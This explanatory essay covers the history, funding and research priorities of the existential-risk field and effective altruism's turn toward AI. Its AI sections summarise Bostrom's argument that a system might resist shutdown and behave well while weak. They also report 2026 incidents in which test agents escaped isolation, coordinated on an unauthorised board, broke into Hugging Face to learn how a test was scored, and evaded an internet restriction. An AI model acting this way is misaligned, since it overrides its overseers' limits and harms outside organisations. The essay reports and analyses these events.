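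Greaves and MacAskill make two replies, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. One is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible results, which Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate with a series of offers. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of good life. You may swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then swap again for a hundred years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 20,000 of them you have about a 1 in 500 million chance of living at all. To avoid this, you must at some point turn down a much longer life because of a tiny extra risk. This shows that every theory has an uncomfortable consequence, but not that fanaticism is the one to accept.

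The other reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough to cause the problem. This argument is more convincing for a government, which can spend billions, than for a single donor.

### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can ignore most of this dispute. They extend the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Posner applied to a particle collider. They propose a ten-year American programme of vaccine research, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

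The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so this would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, it would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion. The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

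The conclusion would reverse if the programme reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, and nobody has measured its effect. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. Their case on pandemics is firmer because it is based on history. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

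They also argue that the longtermist argument would justify policies voters would never accept. If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies. They want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think would reduce existential risk almost as much.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

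Effective altruists still had to decide which risks to work on. They used a framework that Beard and Torres trace to Open Philanthropy. It has three factors:

- Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness depends on how little people already spend on the problem. The less they spend, the larger the percentage increase that an extra dollar buys.

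Multiplying the three factors gives the good done by an extra dollar. The result can be higher for a less likely risk than for a more likely one. To use invented numbers, suppose a war has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and people spend $1 billion a year to prevent it. A plague has only a 0.5 percent chance, but people spend just $10 million a year on it. In both cases, doubling the spending would remove a hundredth of the risk.

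Doubling the spending on the war costs another $1 billion a year and lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 0.00002 points per million dollars. Doubling the spending on the plague costs $10 million and lowers the risk by 0.005 points, or 0.0005 points per million. An extra million therefore lowers the risk 25 times as much if spent on the plague, although the war is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

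This advantage shrinks as people act on it. If spending on the plague rose to $250 million a year and nothing else changed, the two risks would rank equally. The example also assumes that both are equally tractable, but tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. People may neglect a problem because they have overlooked it, or because they have tried to solve it and found that nothing works.

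### From arguments to careers

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 and named it after the approximate number of hours in a career. It offers articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advice. It was first known for suggesting that some people should take well-paid jobs and donate their salaries. Later it put more emphasis on working directly on important problems, and it has ranked AI as the most pressing one since 2016.

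Students often met these ideas through a university group, which might run a reading course of about eight weeks, known as a fellowship. The movement's larger conferences drew more than a thousand people, many of them looking for a job or for someone to hire. At Stanford, an epidemiologist and a historian of climate science taught first-year students a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The university's Existential Risks Initiative also ran research fellowships, and in 2021 it helped start MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers and has since become independent.

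According to Sandberg, Bostrom's institute started its programme for young researchers because job applicants often seemed too narrowly specialised. Its doctoral scholarships went to students of law, engineering, medicine and zoology.

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018, with Hilary Greaves as its first director, to bring the movement's questions into academic philosophy and economics. Open Philanthropy was one of its funders. The institute held 20 workshops and published well over 100 papers, including working papers by outsiders. Its economics programme for recent graduates lists 14 placements, at universities such as Stanford, MIT and Oxford. It also employed some of longtermism's best critics, including Mogensen and David Thorstad. It closed in July 2025, fifteen months after Bostrom's institute did, and its closing notice gives no reason. By then it had got academic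 philosophers to debate longtermism, though many argued against it.

### After 2022

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 hurt the movement badly, partly because its founder had been a famous example of earning money to give it away. That winter Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, surveyed effective altruists. Respondents' satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and more than 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. The survey probably understates the damage, since people who had already left were unlikely to answer it.

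Some people with close ties to the movement also avoided its name. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it was a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI and spend less time building the effective altruist community. It would keep its old articles online and still list some other jobs, but apply a stricter standard to them. 80,000 Hours originally wrote that AGI might arrive by 2030. In early 2026, it changed this to "within the next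 decade", explaining that it now considered 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date.

A newcomer complained in *80 000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community* that 80,000 Hours' decision to pivot to AI lacked transparency and outside input. Another critic wrote that the organisation had effectively declared the search for the best cause finished. Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to choose a more immediate goal as a way of doing good. That is a fair defence of its choice, but many newcomers had relied on 80,000 Hours to compare causes for them.

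### Did the movement make the field or narrow it?

Beard and Torres credit effective altruism with supporting the older institutes and helping to found new ones, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. But the movement did not create the field, since Bostrom's definition, his institute and the 2008 conference all came before Giving What We Can. People outside the movement also contributed much to Baum's institute and the Cambridge centre. Effective altruists made the field far larger by giving young people a reason to join it and a way to earn a living in it.

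There is better evidence that the movement narrowed recruitment than that it narrowed research. Jehn and colleagues found that the published literature kept covering new subjects while the movement grew. Effective altruists also funded work on engineered pandemics, a risk earlier researchers had largely neglected. But Baum struggled to raise money for anything except AI, and most of 80,000 Hours' articles on nuclear security are now old. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its decision leaves other causes more neglected, which by its own framework makes the next person who works on them more valuable. It has suggested that someone else start a careers service for those causes.

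## Who pays for the field, and how concentrated is the money?

Most of the field's money has come from a few people who made fortunes in technology. The sums have grown since 2002, when Bostrom thought a million dollars would make a vast difference to the field. In August 2026 alone, one grant-maker committed $352 million to AI safety work, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

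Before 2014 the sums were small. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute relied on gifts from individuals, including the investor Peter Thiel. Bostrom's institute had to "chase academic funding pots", in the words of an early complaint that Sandberg quotes. The writer feared that this would lead the institute to do less relevant work, and that private donors would then refuse to give because of it.

### Open Philanthropy

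Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. To find ways to spend the money, they worked with GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded to find the most effective charities. Their partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015. Few people were working on the subject, so it paid mainly for training and new research centres. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the example of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains about 100 people per cohort.

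80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist donors gave about $40 million to AI safety in 2019 and about the same to biosecurity. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was committing more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to show that it now advised many donors. That year it directed over $1 billion to all its causes, which include malaria and farm animals. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had mostly followed its advice on global health. Its funding for existential risk therefore probably still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna even more than its total budget does.

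### Jaan Tallinn's fund

Tallinn has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. In its main grant rounds, evaluators judge how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant. Software turns these judgements into suggested grants, and the funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. About 40 other people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve faster grants.

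The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocated $34.33 million in 2025. About $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to other subjects, including fertility, forecasting and mathematics.

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by an online grants platform, puts Moskovitz's share of the fund's $63 million main round at $29 million. Applicants whom Coefficient Giving has turned down can still apply to the SFF, but nearly half the money there now comes from Moskovitz's fortune, which also funds Coefficient.

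### Two cryptocurrency fortunes

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu coins worth about $665 million on paper. Shiba Inu is a joke currency, and its makers had sent him the coins unasked. Selling so many at once would have lowered the price, so the institute presumably raised less.

The gift made the institute rich but did not make it a large grant-maker. A reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guessed it might give $30 million in 2024, but a later estimate in the comments was $5 million. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million.

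Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to spend much faster. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to give away at least $100 million that year. The *Overview* estimates that by August it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects alone. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that it could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

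Even grantees who had already been paid could lose the money, because lawyers in a bankruptcy can try to recover payments that a company made before it failed and share them among its creditors. Many grantees paid after 11 August had to return the money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, so the loss of one large donor made the field more dependent on another.

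### Public money

Governments have paid for some AI safety research, often together with private donors. America's National Science Foundation announced $20 million for 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million alignment research programme, whose other backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Larger public programmes are hard to count as funding for the field. In 2022 Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, but the money covered medicine, farming and defence as well as trustworthy AI. Governments also spend large sums on vaccines, arms inspections and asteroid telescopes without calling any of it existential-risk studies.

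### The new AI fortunes

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million in 2026. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological attacks, but it had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

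Employees of AI companies may become a larger source of funding. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many of the company's employees are sympathetic to effective altruism. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, September 2026) cites an estimate that planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give away nearly $40 billion. Existential-risk work would get only part of the money, and the estimate depends on share prices that could fall before anyone sells.

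### Totals by funder and by risk

The table gives the main available figures in millions of dollars. Italics mark pledges, targets and expectations. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Founders Pledge raises money from entrepreneurs. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects.

| Funder | Risk | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
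|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI | 168 | 351 | *over 1,000* | Grants committed |
| Coefficient Giving | Biological | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September | Grants committed |
| SFF | Mostly AI | 41 | 35 | *64* | Grants organised; some of the 2026 money may still be unpaid |
| Longview | AI | up to about 30 | 60 | *200* | Money directed to grantees |
| Macroscopic | AI | No figure | 30 | *up to 100* | Grants; the 2026 figure covers all its causes |
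| OpenAI Foundation | AI and biological | – | 0 | *250* | Grants |
| Longview and partners | Nuclear | – | *10* | No figure | Size of a new joint fund |
| Founders Pledge | General | about 3 | 10.8 | No figure | Contributions received |
| Long-Term Future Fund | General, mostly AI | 5.4 | 1.2 | Closed in August | Grants |

The rows should not be added together, because some funders give to other funders and a commitment may be paid over several years. Coefficient also has a general fund for catastrophic risks, which made $85 million of grants in 2025. The table omits this fund because its grants may overlap with those in the AI row.

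Very little of this money goes to nuclear risk. The $10 million pledged for it in 2025 was less than 3 percent of what Coefficient committed to AI that year.

### How concentrated is the money?

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index. To calculate it, they write each firm's share as a fraction, square it and add up the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

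The index equals the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. If one funder gives everything, it is 1. If ten funders give equal amounts, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

AI safety in 2025 has the most complete figures. Manifund lists eight funders that gave significant sums:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.522 |
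| Longview | 60 | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 0.000 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 0.000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.000 |
| **Total** | **566** | **100%** | **0.54** |

An index of 0.54 is three times the level above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated (0.18). The field's funding was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half the money (1/0.54 = 1.85 equal funders).

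The inputs are rough. Manifund's figure for Coefficient includes the general fund. Excluding that fund lowers Coefficient's share to 67 percent and the index to 0.48. However, Coefficient's public database leaves out some grants. The funders are also less independent than they appear in the table. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* records a $16 million general-support grant in October 2024 to Longview, the second-largest funder on the list.

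It is hard to tell whether concentration has risen. In the *Overview*'s figures for 2024, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave $63.6 million, or 57 percent of the total, and the concentration index was 0.36. But Coefficient now says it committed $168 million that year to a broader range of AI work, which would raise its share to 78 percent. If every funder gives what Manifund expects in 2026, Coefficient's share will be 54 percent and the index 0.33.

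A centre that spends $3 million a year and gets 72 percent of it from Coefficient would lose about $2.2 million if Coefficient stopped funding it, leaving enough for little more than a quarter of its work. The other seven funders gave $157 million in 2025 and could replace the lost grant with 1.4 percent of that amount if they chose to. But if Coefficient left the field, they would have to give 3.6 times as much as they do now to maintain the field's funding. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million in 2026 to a new research organisation called Resolution, was more than the seven gave in total in 2025.

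A centre that works on volcanoes or famine would find it harder to raise money, because most of those seven funders pay mainly for AI work. In 2025, the SFF gave only about $5 million to causes other than AI.

### When MacArthur left

Nuclear policy has already lost its main private donor. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder with no particular connection to effective altruism, had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s and by most counts supplied between a third and a half of the private money for the subject. In 2021 it announced that it would end this funding by the end of 2023, after an outside evaluation found that it was unlikely to reach its main goal, which concerned the materials used to make nuclear bombs.

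MacArthur gave its grantees more than two years' notice and some final grants, whereas the Future Fund's grantees lost their money almost overnight. The notice let MacArthur's grantees cut their budgets gradually, but no other large donor took MacArthur's place. Private funding fell from roughly $50 million a year to roughly $30 million while Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine.

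Longview helped launch a $10 million nuclear fund in 2025 to revive giving in that area, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The whole fund is smaller than what the MacArthur Foundation used to give to nuclear work in a year. Founders Pledge also funds unofficial talks between rival powers.

### Do donors steer research?

Donors influence what people study because researchers who need a salary can see which subjects are likely to get funding. Tallinn publishes a list of what he wants to support, including speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than open applications, and it helps create organisations it thinks should exist.

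The effect on work outside AI is disputed. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, found that Open Philanthropy's spending on AI had grown while its spending on other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. A reader objected that ALLFED, the Cambridge centre and Baum's institute had all shrunk. Both could be right if most of the non-AI money went to biosecurity specialists instead of centres that study many risks. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* quotes a complaint that, even in biosecurity, the grant-maker is "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" by paying experts to study extremely unlikely disasters.

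Funders may also react to what researchers say in public. In October 2026 the SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, because of public statements that it called contrary to its values. It had already paid him an earlier grant and did not ask for changes to his research. Still, other grantees will have noticed that public remarks can affect funding.

There is also evidence on the other side. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warned in his 2025 letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Open Philanthropy also helped fund critics of longtermism at the Global Priorities Institute. In 2026, the SFF expected one of its three evaluator groups to direct $2–4 million, but that group ended up with $31 million. The funders had evidently not fixed the results in advance. Public funders steer research as well, as the complaint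 about "academic funding pots" shows.

Donors have clearly shaped which questions the field asks, but there is much less evidence that they have changed its answers. Having several donors probably protects researchers best. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The group could lose one of these funders and still have time to look for another.

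### When AI wealth pays to study AI risk

The field's funders had ties to AI companies long before the recent boom. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its public account of the grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in it in 2021. Moskovitz has since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle.

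Because of these ties, the people paying for research on AI risk, or their charities, could gain from the success of the companies under study. The ties don't show that anyone gave dishonest advice. The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict. If one of its grantees found a danger that delayed OpenAI's next model, the foundation's assets might lose value.

To limit the problem, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes one reason to favour those companies, but it does not address donors whose gifts depend on Anthropic's share price. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger told him that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

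Defenders of such gifts usually argue that people at AI companies understand the danger and are giving away money they could have kept. This is a good reason to accept the money, especially once donors have sold their shares and no longer gain from the company's success, but a weaker reason to let donors choose who examines their employer.

The Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish group, avoids the conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. In 2026, it had raised more than $60 million by August.

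## How did artificial intelligence become the field's main concern?

AI became the field's main concern years before anyone had a fortune from AI to donate. In 2002, however, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the likely causes of sudden extinction. He imagined a machine whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. To do so, it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

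By 2008 AI had reached joint first place. At that July's conference in Oxford, the organisers asked participants to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
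| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. AI ranked where it did because of the extinction estimates in the last column. Of the eight dangers in the full survey, it ranked only seventh for the chance of killing a million people. But the medians suggest that participants expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone, whereas they expected most nuclear wars to leave survivors. People who worried about large disasters in general, rather than extinction in particular, would have ranked AI well below war and disease.

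The exact figures are not very reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risks.

Effective altruists took longer to prioritize AI. When their movement's survey first asked about causes in 2015, global poverty was far ahead. In 2019 AI came third, behind global poverty and research on how to choose causes, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. By 2024 it shared first place with global health. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that 35 percent of roughly 1,850 respondents called AI the top priority, and 30 percent said the same of global health.

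Grants also shifted toward AI. In 2019, AI safety and biosecurity received similar sums from effective altruist donors, but in both 2024 and 2025, AI received about 85 percent of the money Coefficient Giving committed to the two fields.

### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk and planned one chapter on AI. Sandberg recalls that the chapter soon got out of hand because the problem was much deeper than Bostrom had expected. Colleagues formed a study group to discuss his drafts and wrote papers of their own.

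In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically on AI. Participants received an early manuscript of the book, and Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, which he had just co-founded. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next to work on technical AI safety. Many AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in the subject, so the institute's staff began to publish at AI conferences.

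*Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called it a "dense meditation", but it became a bestseller. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will probably build machines that match them in general intelligence. Bostrom was reluctant to name a date, but the experts he cited gave a 50 percent chance by 2040.
2. Such a machine could help to design better machines, so its abilities might soon go far beyond ours. The British mathematician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
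3. The first superintelligence might get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody could stop it.
4. A system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
5. Whatever the goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off and if it controls more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. A paperclip maker would have a reason to resist its owners and use up what they need to live.
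6. A system with a harmful goal would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so passing tests would prove little.

Bostrom concluded that people must learn to control a superintelligence before they build one, since they might not get a second attempt.

The second step has a simple mathematical form. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose people supply a constant effort *c*, the system adds an effort equal to its own intelligence *I*, and the difficulty stays at *k*. Then:

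d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) / *k*

If *c* and *k* are both 10, *I* rises by about 1 unit a year when it is close to 0. When it reaches 10, the machine does half the work and *I* rises by 2 units a year. At 90 it rises by 10 a year, and from then on growth is almost exponential. But if the difficulty grows in proportion to *I*, the rate of improvement falls towards a constant and there is no explosion. Bostrom expected the difficulty to stay low around the human level, partly because the owners could buy more computers, but he was judging machines that nobody had built.

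Critics most often object to the fourth step, which shows that an intelligent machine could have a terrible goal but not that people are likely to build one. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models usually interpret requests as people intend them. It therefore seems odd to fear that such a model would treat an order for paperclips as permission to destroy the world.

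Bostrom replied in the book that a superintelligence might understand perfectly well what its makers meant but would still act on the goal they had given it. He is right that understanding a wish differs from sharing it. But his reply leaves open how often training produces harmful goals, and only experiments on real systems can answer that.

### One sentence and three summits

On 30 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a 22-word statement. It said that the world should give the danger of AI wiping out humanity the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who had done most to develop modern AI.

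The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on AI risk did not ask anyone to stop their work, unlike the Future of Life Institute's letter that March, so company heads could sign it and continue developing AI. It also listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that governments already spent heavily on.

That November, 28 countries and the European Union sent representatives to a summit at Bletchley Park in England. All of them, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI might cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test AI models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say at what point they would consider a model too dangerous to release.

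Governments then became somewhat less interested in catastrophic risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Within months both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names. Models kept improving, so better AI did not automatically make politicians more worried.

### The agents of 2026

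In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them from one another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

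OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

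Eight days later another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported that by the end of the month the company had also shelved the release of its next model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

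These incidents support the fifth step of Bostrom's argument better than its other steps. The agents used forbidden means to pursue a fairly ordinary aim, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. But they did not improve themselves or gain an advantage that people could not overcome, and OpenAI contained them. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, Broad and Metz quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who says we are "very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions. He worries much more about an escaped virus.

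### Which cause came first?

Four explanations are common: the force of the argument, the choices of donors, the recruitment of technically trained people, and progress in AI.

At the Oxford institute, the argument for worrying about AI came before both the technical breakthrough and the large donations. The institute held its first AI conference more than a year before the image-recognition breakthrough of autumn 2012, which won many researchers over to neural networks. It still relied mainly on funding from James Martin's school, as the large AI donors had not yet arrived.

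There is some evidence that the argument persuaded effective altruists too. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who put the long-term future first, or who were comfortable with long shots, tended to give AI a higher priority, but these views were only weakly related to support for biosecurity or nuclear security. This fits with people having reasoned their way from longtermism to AI, though people who already feared AI may have found longtermism attractive for that reason.

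The argument cannot explain the timing by itself, however. Good had published its key step 37 years before Bostrom ranked AI fourth.

Donors mostly followed the field's turn towards AI. Musk and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety research in 2015, the year after *Superintelligence* was published. Their money then made AI a much larger part of the field and gave institutes founded to study every existential risk a strong reason to specialise in AI.

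Technically trained people, including Yudkowsky and Tallinn, took part from the beginning, but mass recruitment came later. The first MATS cohort had only five fellows, and AI was already a leading cause by then. The programme has since helped AI remain one. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS reports that over 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security.

Many people also changed their minds after joining. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42 percent of effective altruists had switched causes, and 54 percent of those had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. That is about 23 percent of all respondents, so newcomers with computing degrees cannot account for the whole shift. The survey would not have included anyone who left the movement because of the shift.

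AI progress best explains the growth since 2022. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that recent systems had made him expect superhuman AI much sooner. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving says he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' AI work and each year half expected progress to slow. When it didn't, he came to see fast progress as the default. Better models also made safety experiments more useful, which was one reason his organisation's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It also had reason to expand quickly in 2026 because it expected a wave of new donors and wanted the field to be ready for them.

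Some critics think the argument's early date counts against it. Zack Korman, who was at Oxford when effective altruism was growing there, told Broad and Metz that too many people "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, complained that the framing of the debate predates deep learning and has not changed since.

Critics are right that these predictions came early, and people who have believed something for a decade may well see confirmation of it everywhere. But being early does not make a prediction wrong. Bostrom warned that systems might pursue their goals in ways their makers had forbidden, and some have since done so, though his expectation of a sudden intelligence explosion remains untested.

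### What happened to the other risks?

AI became less dominant in the academic literature. Jehn and colleagues found that research spread over more topics after 2010. They found more publications on AI than on any other danger, but climate change was a close second. In 2020 the number of new papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other group fell or stayed the same. Even some papers on AI argue that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention.

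The count probably understates AI's place in the wider field. It covers only documents that use the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and many AI safety researchers write about their experiments without using either phrase. It also stops in July 2024, before the recent surge in funding.

Work on biological risks grew alongside work on AI. The Oxford institute's biosecurity team warned colleagues in early 2020 to prepare to work from home. The team also studied how investigators might trace an engineered germ to the laboratory that made it. Coefficient's grants for biosecurity have risen fivefold since 2024. But support has slipped among effective altruists. Nearly half of respondents to a 2024 survey called biosecurity a near-top priority, but only 15 percent put it at the top.

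General work on existential risk has declined. Its best-known institute has closed, Baum works alone at his own institute, and effective altruists' support for work on risks other than AI, pandemics and nuclear war has fallen since 2020.

Nuclear risk has fared worst. Jehn and colleagues found no separate group of papers on it, though scholars have studied nuclear war for decades, often in security journals that use other terms. Pedersen and Moss found that effective altruists' support for nuclear security had also fallen from its peak. They date the peak to 2020 but cite the war in Ukraine as a likely cause of it, so it may have come in 2022. The decline does not reflect a general view that the danger has passed. Ord's recent review of how the risks have changed, which Broad and Metz summarise, finds no clear direction for AI or pandemics but concludes that nuclear risk has gone up.

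## How large is the field, and who works in it?

Researchers published just over 150 documents on existential and global catastrophic risk in 2023. About a quarter of them concerned AI, the largest single subject. Most people in the field work on AI. By September 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked for AI safety organisations, compared with 100 to 160 who worked full-time on the worst biological risks.

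There are nearly 30 people working on AI risk for every document on the subject that bibliographers find in a year. Many of these people write a great deal, but they publish it online or at computer science conferences and don't use the phrases that bibliographers search for. Others draft regulations or test models and publish little.

### Sorting 3,437 documents

In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. Many were unrelated to the end of humanity, because "existential risk" can also mean a threat to an industry or to one sick person.

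To separate these from the rest, they used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Suppose there are only three papers. The first, on farming after a volcanic eruption, cites Bostrom's 2002 paper and a study of crop failures. The second, on farming after a nuclear war, cites the same two works. The third, on AI, cites Bostrom's paper and a study of neural networks.

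Each work that two papers both cite strengthens the link between them, but the more papers cite it, the less it adds. Bostrom adds 1/3 because all three papers cite him, while the crop study adds 1/2 because only two do.

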